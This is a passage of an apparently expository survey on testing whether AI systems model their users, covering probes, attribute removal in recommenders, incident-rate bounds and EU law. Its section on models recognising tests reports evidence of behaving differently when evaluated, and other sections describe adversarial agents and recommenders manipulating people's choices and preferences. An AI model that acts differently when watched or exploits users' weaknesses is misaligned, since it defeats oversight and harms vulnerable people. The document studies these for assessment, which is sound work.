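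The adversary did slightly worse with people than in simulation. People chose the target square 70 percent of the time, compared with 76.4 percent for the learner model. The participants came from different groups, which may explain some of the difference. Dezfouli and colleagues also warn that an adversary can push the learner model into situations missing from its training data, where its predictions are unreliable. They used small networks to limit this problem.

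The transfer probably worked so well because the learner model was trained on data from hundreds of people doing the same task, which offered only a few choices. A conversation allows far more replies, so this result does not show that an adversary trained on simulated chatbot users would work on people.

### Where the knowledge of people was

The adversary learned about people only through the learner model, which kept running during the tests in the squares task and the investment game. After each choice a participant made, the learner model updated its internal state, which summarised that person's history. The adversary took this state as input and chose the next reward or repayment. Its weights held the strategy for exploiting the information in that state.

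In the task with the rare shape, the adversary received only the trial number and how often each shape had appeared, with no information about the participant. It made the rare shape more common toward the end, when people in the training data had made more errors. It therefore exploited a weakness of people in general without modelling any individual.

Dezfouli and colleagues also tested each adversary on the kind of player it was not trained for. Simulated players using Q-learning, a simple learning algorithm, chose the target only 55.2 percent of the time when they faced the adversary trained against the human learner model. In the reverse test, the result was 58.1 percent. The strategies were thus specific to the kind of player. But *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* lists ten units for the human learner model and five for the Q-learning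 one, so an adversary built for one could not have read the other's state directly. Each adversary presumably kept its own learner model in these tests. If so, the results show that the adversary and its learner model were specialised as a pair, but not which of the two networks was responsible.

An assessor would have to test the complete system, including any separate memory or user profile. This is because the adversary's weights do not contain the record of the individual, and the learner model only makes predictions and does not pursue a goal.

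### When the model recognises the test

The adversary in these games received only choices and outcomes, but a chatbot receives text, which can reveal that the user is not real. If the chatbot's user model represents the user as a tester or a program, the chatbot could behave better than usual because someone is checking, or worse because no one can be harmed.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classify its own conversations as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9 to 100 percent of conversations from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38 percent of real ChatGPT conversations. In its reasoning, the model mostly cited obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions.

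Models find it harder to recognize tests when the conversations are more varied. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 conversations, 413 of them from tests. The models' AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each company's series did best. Part of the score can come from irrelevant cues, since every model rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than those written by other models.

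These experiments measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked, but not whether it does so unprompted or acts on it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes could distinguish test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. As with probes for user attributes, that result needs a comparison with a text classifier, which could also learn to spot exam questions. Several earlier experiments that Li and colleagues cite provide stronger evidence, because steering or ablating directions related to test awareness changed models' behaviour on safety tests.

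Replaying real conversations can make a model less likely to recognize that it is being tested. The OpenAI researchers kept each conversation up to one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified these conversations as tests at a rate much closer to the rate for real use than to the rate for traditional tests. The method also needs no invented users, but it usually covers only one reply and cannot show how the user would have responded.

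### People whose vulnerabilities researchers measured

Suppose lonely people become more attached to a chatbot than others do. The chatbot may treat them differently, or it may treat everyone alike but affect lonely people more. Only different treatment would be evidence of a user model. Akbulut and colleagues made this distinction in nine studies with 10,101 participants, measuring how often the model used manipulative techniques separately from how much people's beliefs or behaviour changed compared with a control group.

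Most of the recent evidence on measured traits concerns the effect on people, and it is mixed:

| Study | Trait measured | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| *Just the Facts* (2026) | Trust in AI | Talking to an AI reduced conspiracy beliefs by 10.7 points even in people with low trust; greater trust may have helped modestly |
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) | Mental health conditions, social health, loneliness, self-esteem and neuroticism | Vulnerable people did not report a greater social impact (*p* = 0.40) |
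| *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) | Attachment tendencies and emotional avoidance | People with high scores tended to be lonelier after a month of daily use |

The companion study's negative result does not prove that vulnerable people are affected equally, and dividing participants into two groups discards differences within each group. The association with loneliness does not prove that the chatbot caused the loneliness, because people with these traits might have been lonelier anyway. Persuasion can also have too little effect overall for a comparison of groups to be informative. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), for example, an assistant covertly argued for one side of the debate on universal basic income.

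There is less evidence of different treatment. In the retail experiment by Seshadri and colleagues, the agent completed 50.6 percent of tasks for American speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent for speakers of African American English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1 and 33.4 percent, though only 22 speakers of African American English were in that age group. The simulator was also a worse substitute for speakers of African American English, with an average error of 20.3 percentage points compared with 11.7. The tasks were the same for both groups, but participants wrote their own messages, so the agent may have misunderstood the wording of speakers of African American English without inferring anything about them.

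The study of loneliness also found that the chatbot tended to answer emotionally when users talked about personal matters, so it may have been responding to the topic, as it would with anyone. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) controlled for this by assigning neuroticism to simulated users. The assistant attributed thoughts and feelings to neurotic users more often, but a language model generated those users' messages, and real people may express neuroticism differently.

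Researchers could test how the replies affect people by showing the same prepared replies to people with high and low measured loneliness. They could separately test whether the chatbot treats lonely users differently by comparing its replies to matched messages with and without signs of loneliness.

### Testing without harming vulnerable people

Researchers cannot have a chatbot encourage recovering addicts to take drugs and see whether they do, so they cannot run the most direct test of whether the harm to gameable users in simulations would occur with real people.

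Researchers can instead study influence where little is at stake. An ethics committee approved the experiments by Dezfouli and colleagues. Participants gave their consent, received 40 cents, and could earn one more cent for each reward in the squares task. Such experiments can show that an adversary's strategy works on people, but someone who can be led to choose the wrong square when only a cent is at stake might still resist pressure to gamble away their savings.

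Experiments on beliefs carry a greater risk of harm, so participants need more protection. Moore and colleagues obtained ethics approval, warned participants about contentious topics, let them stop at any time and told them afterwards that they had been talking to a language model. Shen and colleagues had to conceal the chatbot's incentives, some of them harmful, because people who knew about them would have reacted differently, but they explained the incentives fully at the end. Explaining the deception afterwards can correct a mistaken belief about investing, but it may not undo the damage if the deception worsened a mental health crisis.

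Existing records let researchers study influence without exposing anyone to more of it. The arguments on ChangeMyView had already succeeded or failed before anyone used them to test simulators. Companies have much larger records. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from users who had allowed their data to be used to improve models. Outsiders can instead replay public collections such as WildChat. Predictions of misbehaviour rates based on 100,000 WildChat conversations per model were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on recent ChatGPT conversations.

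An assessor could apply this method to vulnerable users by selecting conversations that show signs of distress, removing those signs from a copy of each, and having the chatbot reply to both versions. No user would receive the replies, so the test could not harm anyone. A consistent difference between the replies would be evidence that the chatbot treats distressed users differently, but it would not show whether the replies would have harmed them.

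## Testing recommender systems and game-playing agents

A film recommender or a game-playing agent produces no text about the people it interacts with, so an assessor cannot question it about how it models them. Its designers may not have intended it to model anyone. Researchers can still train probes on such a system, edit its activations, change the person it interacts with, or train it on simulated users.

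### From a list of films to the user's gender

*Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training* (Ganhör, Penz and colleagues, 2022) studied a recommender called MultVAE. Its input is a user's history, a list **x** with a 1 for each film the user has rated and a 0 for every other film. An encoder compresses this list into a much shorter vector **z**, and a decoder turns **z** into a score for every film. The system recommends the films with the highest scores.

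The researchers used two datasets, one with 6,040 users and 3,416 films and the other with 19,972 listeners and 99,639 music tracks. The recommender's input did not include anyone's gender or how much they had liked a film. After training the recommender, the researchers froze it and trained a small neural network to predict gender from **z**. Privacy researchers call such a network an attacker, which is another name for a probe. The probe's balanced accuracy was 0.71 for films and 0.72 for music, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

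These scores need a baseline, because a classifier might predict gender equally well from the list of films. *Encoded but Exposed* (Beková and Alves, 2026) cites an earlier study that inferred gender from ratings alone. The attacker's success therefore shows that the vector exposes the user's gender, but not that the recommender inferred it.

MultVAE's decoder gets all its information about the user from **z**, so removing information about gender from this one vector would be enough to stop the recommendations from depending on gender.

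### Training the attribute away

Ganhör and colleagues tried to remove gender with adversarial training. They attached a second network, the adversary, which learns to predict gender from **z** while the encoder learns to make it fail. If *L*_rec is the recommender's error and *L*_adv the adversary's, training looks for

min over encoder and decoder, max over adversary, of *L*_rec − *L*_adv.

The adversary is trained to minimize its error, while the encoder is trained to maximize that error and still support good recommendations. After training, the researchers froze the recommender and trained a new attacker on **z**.

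*Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders* (Escobedo, Ganhör and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to gender and age together, with one adversary for each. *LEGO* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) adjusted the user vectors of recommenders that were already trained. For each attribute, it creates a version of the vectors that lowers an estimate of the information in them about that attribute, while keeping them within a fixed distance of the originals. It then takes a weighted average of these versions.

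The table gives the attackers' balanced accuracy and the recommendations' NDCG, a measure of quality with a maximum of 100. NDCG is high when the first ten recommendations include items the user chose, especially near the top. The three studies measured NDCG differently, so its values are comparable only within a method.

| Method | Recommender and data | Gender recovered, before | After | NDCG, before | After |
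|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary for gender | MultVAE, films | 70.7% | 57.2% | 62.1 | 59.3 |
| Adversary for gender | MultVAE, music | 71.7% | 60.9% | 21.1 | 20.6 |
| Adversaries for gender and age | MultVAE, films | 69.8% | 57.1% | 62.7 | 61.2 |
| Adversaries for gender and age | MultVAE, music | 67.0% | 52.8% | 47.5 | 45.9 |
| Adjusted vectors | MultVAE, films | 72.1% | 53.2% | 4.4 | 4.4 |
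| Adjusted vectors | LightGCN, films | 71.3% | 51.2% | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Adjusted vectors | NCF, films | 76.1% | 47.5% | 4.1 | 4.0 |

The loss of quality in the first two rows was statistically significant, but removing gender may not have caused it. Ganhör and colleagues picked the version of the ordinary recommender with the best NDCG. For the other recommender, they picked the version whose adversary did worst, which came late in training, when the quality of both recommenders had already declined a little. At the end of its training, the ordinary recommender scored 59.1 and 20.6, which was not significantly different from the other recommender's scores.

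Removing one attribute can leave another in place. When Escobedo and colleagues removed only age from the film recommender, attackers still recovered gender with 69.3 percent accuracy. An assessor therefore has to test each attribute of interest separately.

### Why a lower recovery rate is not proof of removal

As Ganhör and colleagues increased the pressure on the encoder, the adversary's accuracy on the film data fell close to 50 percent. The attackers they trained afterwards were consistently more accurate than the adversary. The encoder had learned to keep one particular network from predicting gender, but it left some information that another network could use. A different network might recover more than the attackers did.

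An attacker's loss sets only a lower limit on the information in the vector, by the identity of Zhu and Rudzicz. With equal numbers of men and women, a loss of 0.9 bits shows that the vector contains at least 0.1 bits about gender. A loss of 1 bit gives a lower limit of zero, but showing that the vector contains no information about gender would require an upper limit.

Yu and colleagues aim for such a limit. A helper network *q* learns to give the probability of attribute *t* for a vector **z**, and their method then minimises

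E[log *q*(*t* | **z**)] for users' own attributes − E[log *q*(*t* | **z**)] for randomly reassigned attributes.

This quantity is at least as large as the information in the vectors if *q* gives the true probabilities, but it can be smaller if *q* is learned. For example, a helper network that gives every user even odds makes the difference 0, even if the vectors reveal everyone's gender. Yu and colleagues' theorem compares their two-step procedure with removing all the attributes at once, and doesn't limit how much information remains. Linear erasure has a guarantee, but only against linear predictors.

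The choice of attacker therefore matters. Escobedo and colleagues gave their attackers the same architecture as their adversaries, so their test was fairly narrow. *Reproducibility Companion Paper* (2025) describes tests of two other removal methods against two kinds of attacker, a neural network and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. An assessor can try several kinds of attacker and report the highest score.

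Someone without access to the vectors could also try to infer users' traits from their recommendations. *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (2026) reports classifiers that predicted gender from lists of recommended films with up to 76.4 percent accuracy. But about 72 percent of the users in that dataset are men, so always guessing "male" would be almost as accurate, unless the researchers balanced the numbers of men and women.

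### Recommenders that change what users want

A recommender can also influence the preferences it is supposed to serve. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied this with simulated users whose preferences they could observe exactly. They represented a user's preferences as a point **u** on a unit circle and each item as a point **x**. The user's engagement with an item is ⟨**u**, **x**⟩, the cosine of the angle between the two points, which is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for an item directly opposite.

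At each step, the recommender shows a selection of items and the user picks one, usually one close to their preferences. The user's preferences then drift toward those the user expects similar selections to satisfy. All users start with preferences near 130 degrees. The simulation makes choices more predictable around 80 degrees and especially around 270 degrees, so a recommender could get the most engagement from users at 270.

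With random recommendations, users' preferences stayed fairly spread out and drifted mostly toward 80 degrees. A policy trained by reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement concentrated them around 270 degrees, on the far side of the circle from where most users had started. A policy trained to maximise only immediate engagement had a similar but weaker effect.

To measure the shift, Carroll and colleagues scored the chosen items by the user's preferences at the time, the user's initial preferences, and the "natural" preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations. The table gives the total scores over an interaction.

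| Policy | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, all three scores rewarded | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term policy looks best on current engagement alone, but the same users would have found its items worthless under their original preferences. Rewarding all three scores largely prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30 percent.

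The researchers define the size of a shift as the first score minus one of the others. For the long-term policy, the shift from the initial preferences is 7.49 − (−0.08) = 7.57. For the policy in the last row, it is 5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93. A distance cannot be negative, so the measure reflects how well the items suit the old preferences compared with the new ones rather than how far the preferences have moved.

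Nobody can observe real users' preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a network to infer them from choices. It ranked the policies correctly but scored the manipulative ones too highly. For a long-term policy trained on this network's simulated users, it estimated a natural-preference score of 1.48, but the true score was −1.83. Its estimates for the policies trained to maximize all three scores were much closer to the true values.

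The experiment shows what long-term optimisation can do to users, but it is not a test for a tacit user model. The policy's input included estimates of each user's preferences. Since all the users started in the same region, the policy could also have pushed them toward 270 degrees without distinguishing between them, much as the adversary of Dezfouli and colleagues exploited a general weakness in the rare-shape task. Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which manipulation increases the policy's reward, and they acknowledge that real settings may differ.

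### Reading another agent's goal

In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) trained three agents to cover three landmarks, one each, without colliding. Each agent's input is 14 numbers giving its own velocity and position, and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other two agents. The input does not include the other agents' destinations.

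The researchers recorded 4,000 games and trained linear probes to predict, from one agent's activations, which landmark another agent would end up covering. On the first hidden layer, the probes were right 50 to 70 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing, and their accuracy rose as the game went on. Probes on the second layer did worse, perhaps because that layer is more involved in choosing an action. The agent's output contained no information about the others' goals.

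Probes on the 14 input numbers, which serve as a baseline, also did worse than those on the first layer. This shows that the network had made the other agents' goals easier for a linear probe to detect. Part of the score may still come from the agent's own plan. If an agent is heading for landmark 1 and all three landmarks end up covered, each of the other agents must be at landmark 2 or 3. A probe that detected only the agent's own goal could then be right half the time, but not 70 percent of the time.

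Probes scored much higher in an earlier version of the training because the agents' goals varied too little. In one run, agent 3 covered landmark 3 in 99 percent of successful games, so a probe could predict its goal by always giving the same answer. Matiisen and colleagues therefore shuffled the agents' order in every game before running the main test.

They exposed these habits by replacing a trained agent's partners with two programs that always went to fixed landmarks, which left one landmark free. Agent 3's team covered all the landmarks in 78 percent of games when landmark 3 was free, but in only 5 percent when landmark 1 was free and 2 percent when landmark 2 was. The agent had learned a routine that suited its training partners and could not adapt to others.

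In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) studied when agents learn to adapt. They trained agents with a memory to make soup in a simulated kitchen, alongside partners who differed in how fast they prepared ingredients and how fast they served. Probes on an agent's memory predicted these speeds best when the agent could decide which task its partner did. Without that control, an agent trained with the same variety of partners encoded less about them than an agent trained with a single partner.

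When the researchers swapped the partner's strengths halfway through a game, the agent switched its partner to the other task and soup production recovered. The study covers only one cooperative game, but it suggests that assessors should look hardest for user models in systems that can influence what users do.

Card counting is a natural baseline for probes of card-playing agents. *IRumAI* (2026) reports a linear probe that predicted an opponent's hidden cards from the activations of a policy trained to play Indian rummy. The baseline gave equal probability to every card whose location was unknown. The probe's AUC was 3.4 points higher, and its 13 most likely cards included 9.9 percentage points more of the opponent's hand. But the baseline doesn't account for which cards the opponent picked up or discarded. The probe may only be decoding a record of those moves, so a stronger baseline would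 include them.

### Editing what the network represents about a player

Unlike these three experiments, the one in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) edited the network's activations. The network was trained to predict the next character in 16 million records of human chess games, which listed the moves but not the players' ratings. A linear probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5 percent accuracy, compared with 69.3 percent on a network with random weights.

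Karvonen then derived a direction for skill, for example by subtracting the average activations in 2,000 games played by weak players from those in 2,000 games played by strong ones. The table shows how often the network beat a chess program set to its easiest level.

| Starting position | No edit | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

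Subtracting the direction might have made the network play worse only by damaging it, but damage is unlikely to explain the rise from 16.7 to 43.2 percent. Karvonen suggests that, after 20 random moves, the network predicts the moves of a weak player, and that the edit counteracts this. The direction could still represent good moves more than it represents a skilled player.

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a network that predicts a chess player's next move from the position and the player's rating. This let them vary the rating while keeping the position fixed. They selected positions where the prediction changed from a blunder to the best move as the rating rose. In these positions, Maia-2 predicted the best move 14.4 percent of the time for ratings below 1200 and 89.4 percent for ratings from 1800 to 1999. Yet probes for 172 chess concepts, such as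 a threat to a particular piece, were about 96 percent accurate at every rating.

Strengthening the features related to these concepts raised the lowest group's figure from 14.4 to 42.7 percent, while strengthening random features raised it only to 16.3 percent. Maia-2 evidently represented the threats for weak players too, but used those representations less. By analogy, a chatbot could represent a fact equally well for two users but mention it to only one. Probes for that fact would not reveal this difference.

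Researchers could test the soup-making agent with similar edits, changing its memory so that a slow server registers as fast and checking whether the agent then tells that partner to serve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes comparable edits to a game-playing agent's own plan, where adding a probe's directions to the activations changed what the agent did. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) adds that in games with several players, researchers should replay the rest of the game after an edit, because one altered move changes the history behind all later decisions.

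Researchers can also check whether an edit to a network's model of an agent has the intended meaning. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) does this for a network designed to predict other agents' goals. The researchers edited the belief or desire that the network attributed to an agent and gave a simulated agent the same belief or desire. They then compared the network's prediction with the goal the simulated agent pursued.

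### What a restricted input rules out

A chatbot accepts any text, so nobody can list in advance everything a user might reveal. The landmark agents, by contrast, receive only 14 numbers and have no memory. Their input doesn't include a partner's current speed or what it did in an earlier game, so they cannot respond to either.

If an attribute is statistically independent of everything a network has received, the data-processing inequality implies that the network's activations contain no information about that attribute. This can support a claim of absence, which a failed probe cannot. Mon-Williams and colleagues arranged this independence in a game by choosing the partners' speeds at random, so an agent's memory could not reflect them before play began. As expected, probes did no better at that point than a baseline trained on random data.

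Restricting the input is less effective when the remaining data depend on the attribute. Mon-Williams and colleagues also trained "blind" agents that could perceive only their own position and orientation, and what was on their square or in their hands. With unfamiliar partners, blind agents trained with varied partners averaged 9.43 soups per game. Those trained with a single partner averaged 5.8, and agents without a memory averaged 1.08. Although the blind agents could not see their partners, a partner's competence affects what happens to the soup.

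A user's film history depends on them in many more ways. MultVAE's vector contained information about gender even though gender was not part of the model's input. Beková and Alves also cite work showing that a few ratings can be distinctive enough to identify a person in an anonymised dataset.

It is also harder to change the user while keeping the task the same, because MultVAE, unlike a chatbot, receives no separate question. Its only input is the history, which serves as both the evidence about the user and the basis for the recommendations. Replacing films that mostly women watch with films that mostly men watch changes both the user's apparent gender and their apparent taste. If the recommendations then change, taste alone may explain it.

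## What an assessor can state after the tests

After testing a chatbot, an assessor has to explain the results to a developer, a regulator or the public. A claim that others can check specifies the version of the system, the users and tasks in the test, and what the assessor measured. "The chatbot knows its users' gender" specifies none of these. "In 800 conversations about mortgages, a linear probe on layer 20 predicted the user's gender better than a classifier that saw only the text" is narrower, but another assessor could repeat the test and dispute the result.

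| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open | Most useful next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe above the floor | The activations make the attribute easier to predict than the surface features do | Whether the network uses the information, and how much of the inference the probe makes itself | Copy in activations from a matched conversation with a different user and compare the answers |
| Probe at the floor | This probe found nothing beyond the surface features, at this place and in these data | Whether the network has inferred the attribute | Run the probe on a case where the attribute is known to be present, then on data with more headroom |
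| Successful steering | Adding the direction can change the answer | Whether the direction affects answers in ordinary use | Leave the cue in the text, reset the direction to its value without the cue, and see how much of the cue's effect disappears |
| Ablation without effect | The answers to these tasks did not depend on the removed component at the edited layers | Other layers, non-linear encodings and other tasks | Look for the attribute in the edited activations with a non-linear probe, then erase it at every layer |
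| Difference between identities | The cue changes the measured output | Whether the network represents a person or reacts to a word | Signal the same attribute with unrelated cues |
| No difference between identities | Any average effect on this output is probably within the confidence interval | Other outputs, opposite effects on individuals, and a default that already fits both users | Add users whom the suspected default clearly does not fit, and measure more outputs |
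| No targeting of simulated users | The rate of harm to users like these is probably below a calculable bound | Real people, weaknesses that nobody simulated, and a model that recognises the test | Replay real conversations with and without signs of vulnerability |

Several results together can support a stronger claim. Suppose a probe for gender scores above the floor, copying in activations from a matched conversation with a man changes the mortgage explanation, and names and hobbies change the explanation in the same direction as a stated gender. The assessor can then say that the chatbot very probably represents the user's gender and uses it when it explains mortgages.

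Negative results don't accumulate as evidence the way positive results do. A probe can fail for many reasons unrelated to what the network represents, and several activation-based methods missed a planted user gender in most trials. When reporting an absence, an assessor can usually make a more useful claim about behaviour, because they can calculate an upper bound on the rate of harmful replies.

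### Upper bounds from tests without incidents

Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful reply in a share *p* of conversations, and an assessor finds none in *n* independent conversations. The probability of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 is −ln 0.05 (2.996) rounded up. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the formula to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

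If a test with 1,000 random users produces no incident, the 95 percent upper bound on the incident rate is 0.3 percent. But Williams and colleagues still found targeting when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable. At that share, the sample contains about 20 vulnerable users, and the bound for that group is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9 percent. A chatbot that harmed one in seven vulnerable users would still have about a 5 percent chance of passing the test without an incident.

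| Vulnerable users tested, no incident | Random users needed to include that many, on average | Upper bound for the vulnerable group |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 2,950 | 5% |
| 299 | 14,950 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 149,750 | 0.1% |

A random sample of 1,000 users would usually include between 12 and 29 vulnerable ones, which puts the bound between 22 percent (with 12) and 10 percent (with 29). An assessor who wants to be 95 percent sure of including at least 299 vulnerable users needs to sample about 16,400 users at random.

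An assessor who knows how common vulnerable users are can limit the possible rate of harm among them without knowing who they are. If the overall rate of harm is at most 0.3 percent and 2 percent of users are vulnerable, the rate among vulnerable users is at most 0.3/2, or 15 percent, even if all the harm falls on them. Knowing who they are makes the test much smaller, however, because the assessor can then test 299 vulnerable users directly instead of 14,950 random ones.

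If an incident occurs, the assessor cannot leave it out and report the rest. A test designed to allow one incident needs 473 vulnerable users to reach the 1 percent bound.

Dividing users into groups can make the upper bound on the overall incident rate too pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such bounds compounds their pessimism. For example, if four groups of 250 users each have no incidents, the bound for each group is 1.2 percent. Averaging the four bounds gives 1.2 percent for the whole population, but treating the same 1,000 users as one group gives 0.3 percent.

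An assessor who wants a separate guarantee for every group needs to test more users per group. Each 95 percent bound has up to a 5 percent chance of being too low, so among ten groups at least one bound could easily be wrong. To be 95 percent confident in all ten bounds at once, the assessor can allow each a 0.5 percent chance of being too low. A bound of 1 percent then requires 528 users per group instead of 299.

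A low bound on the rate of harm can also be consistent with many harmful conversations. If a service has 100 million conversations a day and 2 percent of them are with vulnerable users, a 1 percent rate of harm in that group would mean 20,000 harmful conversations a day.

### How the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that the conversations are independent, the assessor notices every incident, and the users and the system behave in the test as they do outside it.

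| Assumption | How it can fail | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations are independent | 1,000 conversations come from only 50 user profiles | The evidence may be worth only 50 conversations, which raises the bound from 0.3% to 5.8% |
| The judge catches every incident | The judge misses half of them | The bound from 299 vulnerable users rises from 1% to 2% |
| The estimated share of vulnerable users is correct | The share is 0.5%, not 2% | 14,950 random users include about 75 vulnerable ones, and the bound is 3.9% |
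| Test users resemble real ones | No simulated user has the weakness that matters | The test gives no bound for people who have it |
| The system behaves as it normally does | The model recognises the test, or the developer retrains it afterwards | The bound applies only to the tested version under test conditions |
| One conversation is long enough | The harm builds up over weeks | The test cannot detect it |

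An assessor can allow for dependence between conversations, missed incidents and a wrong estimate of the group's size when calculating the result. For instance, the assessor can mix known harmful replies into a judge's input to measure how many incidents it misses. Adding more test users of the same kind does not solve the remaining problems. If the simulator cannot imitate loneliness, for example, even a million simulated conversations give no bound on the incident rate among lonely people.

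### What a restricted input guarantees

An assessor can sometimes tell from a system's design that it has no model of a particular user attribute. A system cannot infer an attribute that is statistically independent of its input, meaning the input has the same probability distribution for every value of the attribute. This holds for every layer, encoding and probe, including probes not yet invented.

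If a tool that summarises the day's news receives the same article for everyone and no information about the reader, the assessor can state without running any probes that the tool doesn't infer the reader's gender.

The guarantee covers only inferences about individuals, so the tool may still make general assumptions about its readers, as the models with a planted gender did about their users. The guarantee also requires that everyone use the same weights. If a company fine-tuned a separate copy for each customer, the weights could carry information about that customer.

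The input is everything the system receives, including the time of day, stored memories and whatever the developer adds to the prompt. Checking each item separately is not enough, because two items that are each independent of an attribute can together determine it, as in the example of the user's first language.

Interaction can also destroy independence. Once the user replies to a summary, the reply becomes part of the input and may reveal their gender.

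A small dependence weakens the guarantee but doesn't make it useless. Suppose half the users are women and the input carries at most 0.01 bits of information about gender. Fano's inequality, a theorem that links information to error rates, then implies that no predictor can correctly predict gender from the input more than about 56 percent of the time. But the limit on the information usually has to come from the design, for example because everyone gets the same input or a random draw decides who gets which input.

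### When success implies a model

Theory can also support a claim that a user model is present. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works. If the environment includes people, this includes learning how they respond to what the agent does.

The theorem describes an environment by its states *s*, the actions *a* available to the agent, and the probability *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) that an action leads from one state to another. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* steps, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent receives a goal and has to succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible policy would. If it does this for every goal of up to *n* steps, its policy determines an estimate *P̂* of each probability, with an error of at most

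√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. Take an invented sales assistant and the probability that an undecided customer buys after being offered a discount. The assistant can pursue either of two outcomes over the next 100 such offers:

- start with a greeting, and have at most *k* offers lead to a sale
- start with a question, and have more than *k* offers lead to a sale

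The assistant cannot control how many customers buy, so it has to start with the move for the more likely outcome. If the true probability is 0.3, a good assistant will ask the question when *k* is 10 and give the greeting when *k* is 50. An assessor can vary *k* to find where the choice switches, which should be close to 30. This requires no access to the activations.

For *P* = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 6.8 percentage points if the agent can handle goals of 101 steps, and 2.2 points for 1,001 steps. The formula gives no useful bound for single-step goals.

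Richens and colleagues also proved that this is not just a weakness of the formula. They constructed a short-sighted policy that is optimal for goals due immediately after the first action, whatever the transition probability is, so nobody can infer that probability from the policy's choices. A system that optimises only its next result may therefore have a model of how people respond, but we cannot conclude that it does from its success alone.

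The proof doesn't apply to narrow systems, for a different reason. It requires success at a particular set of either-or choices, though not at every possible goal. A recommender trained only to maximise viewing time has one goal, so nobody can offer it those choices. It may have found a routine that works on most people, like the agent that always went to landmark 3.

In an experiment with a randomly generated environment of 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even from agents that failed completely at some goals. The theorem gives no guarantee for such agents, so the method may work in more cases than the proof covers. However, this environment is far simpler than a conversation.

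The theorem doesn't fit people well. It requires that the agent be able to get from any state to any other, but a customer who has gambled away their savings may never get them back. It also requires fixed probabilities, whereas people learn from experience. And it assumes that the agent can see the full state, including anything about the customer's mood that affects the outcome.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the last of these requirements and extends the result to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below one half. The goals must still concern the real states, because an agent whose goals concern only its observations can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. A system judged by clicks may therefore not need to represent the mood of the user who makes them.

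Even where the theorem applies, the model may describe customers in general. The model includes an individual's attribute only if that attribute is part of the state and changes how the person responds. Richens and colleagues add that their proof shows that the policy encodes a model, but does not show that the agent uses it to plan. Their method can also miss knowledge that a probe would find, for example in an agent that understands its environment but plans badly.

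### A legal rule that does not ask about internal representations

For some decisions, it hardly matters whether a system has a user model. Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system's aim or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added bans on non-consensual AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material to Article 5, but left point (b) unchanged.

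The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* define exploitation as objectively making use of a vulnerability in a harmful way. They require a plausible causal link from the exploitation to the distorted behaviour, and from that behaviour to the harm. The provider need not have intended any of this. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice of the European Union gives the authoritative interpretation.

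This test does not depend on what the network represents. A chatbot that infers that its user is French and quotes prices in euros has a user model but does not exploit anyone. A system with no model of individual users could conceivably break the rule by using the same sales tactic on everyone, if the tactic worked on children because of their age and caused them significant harm.

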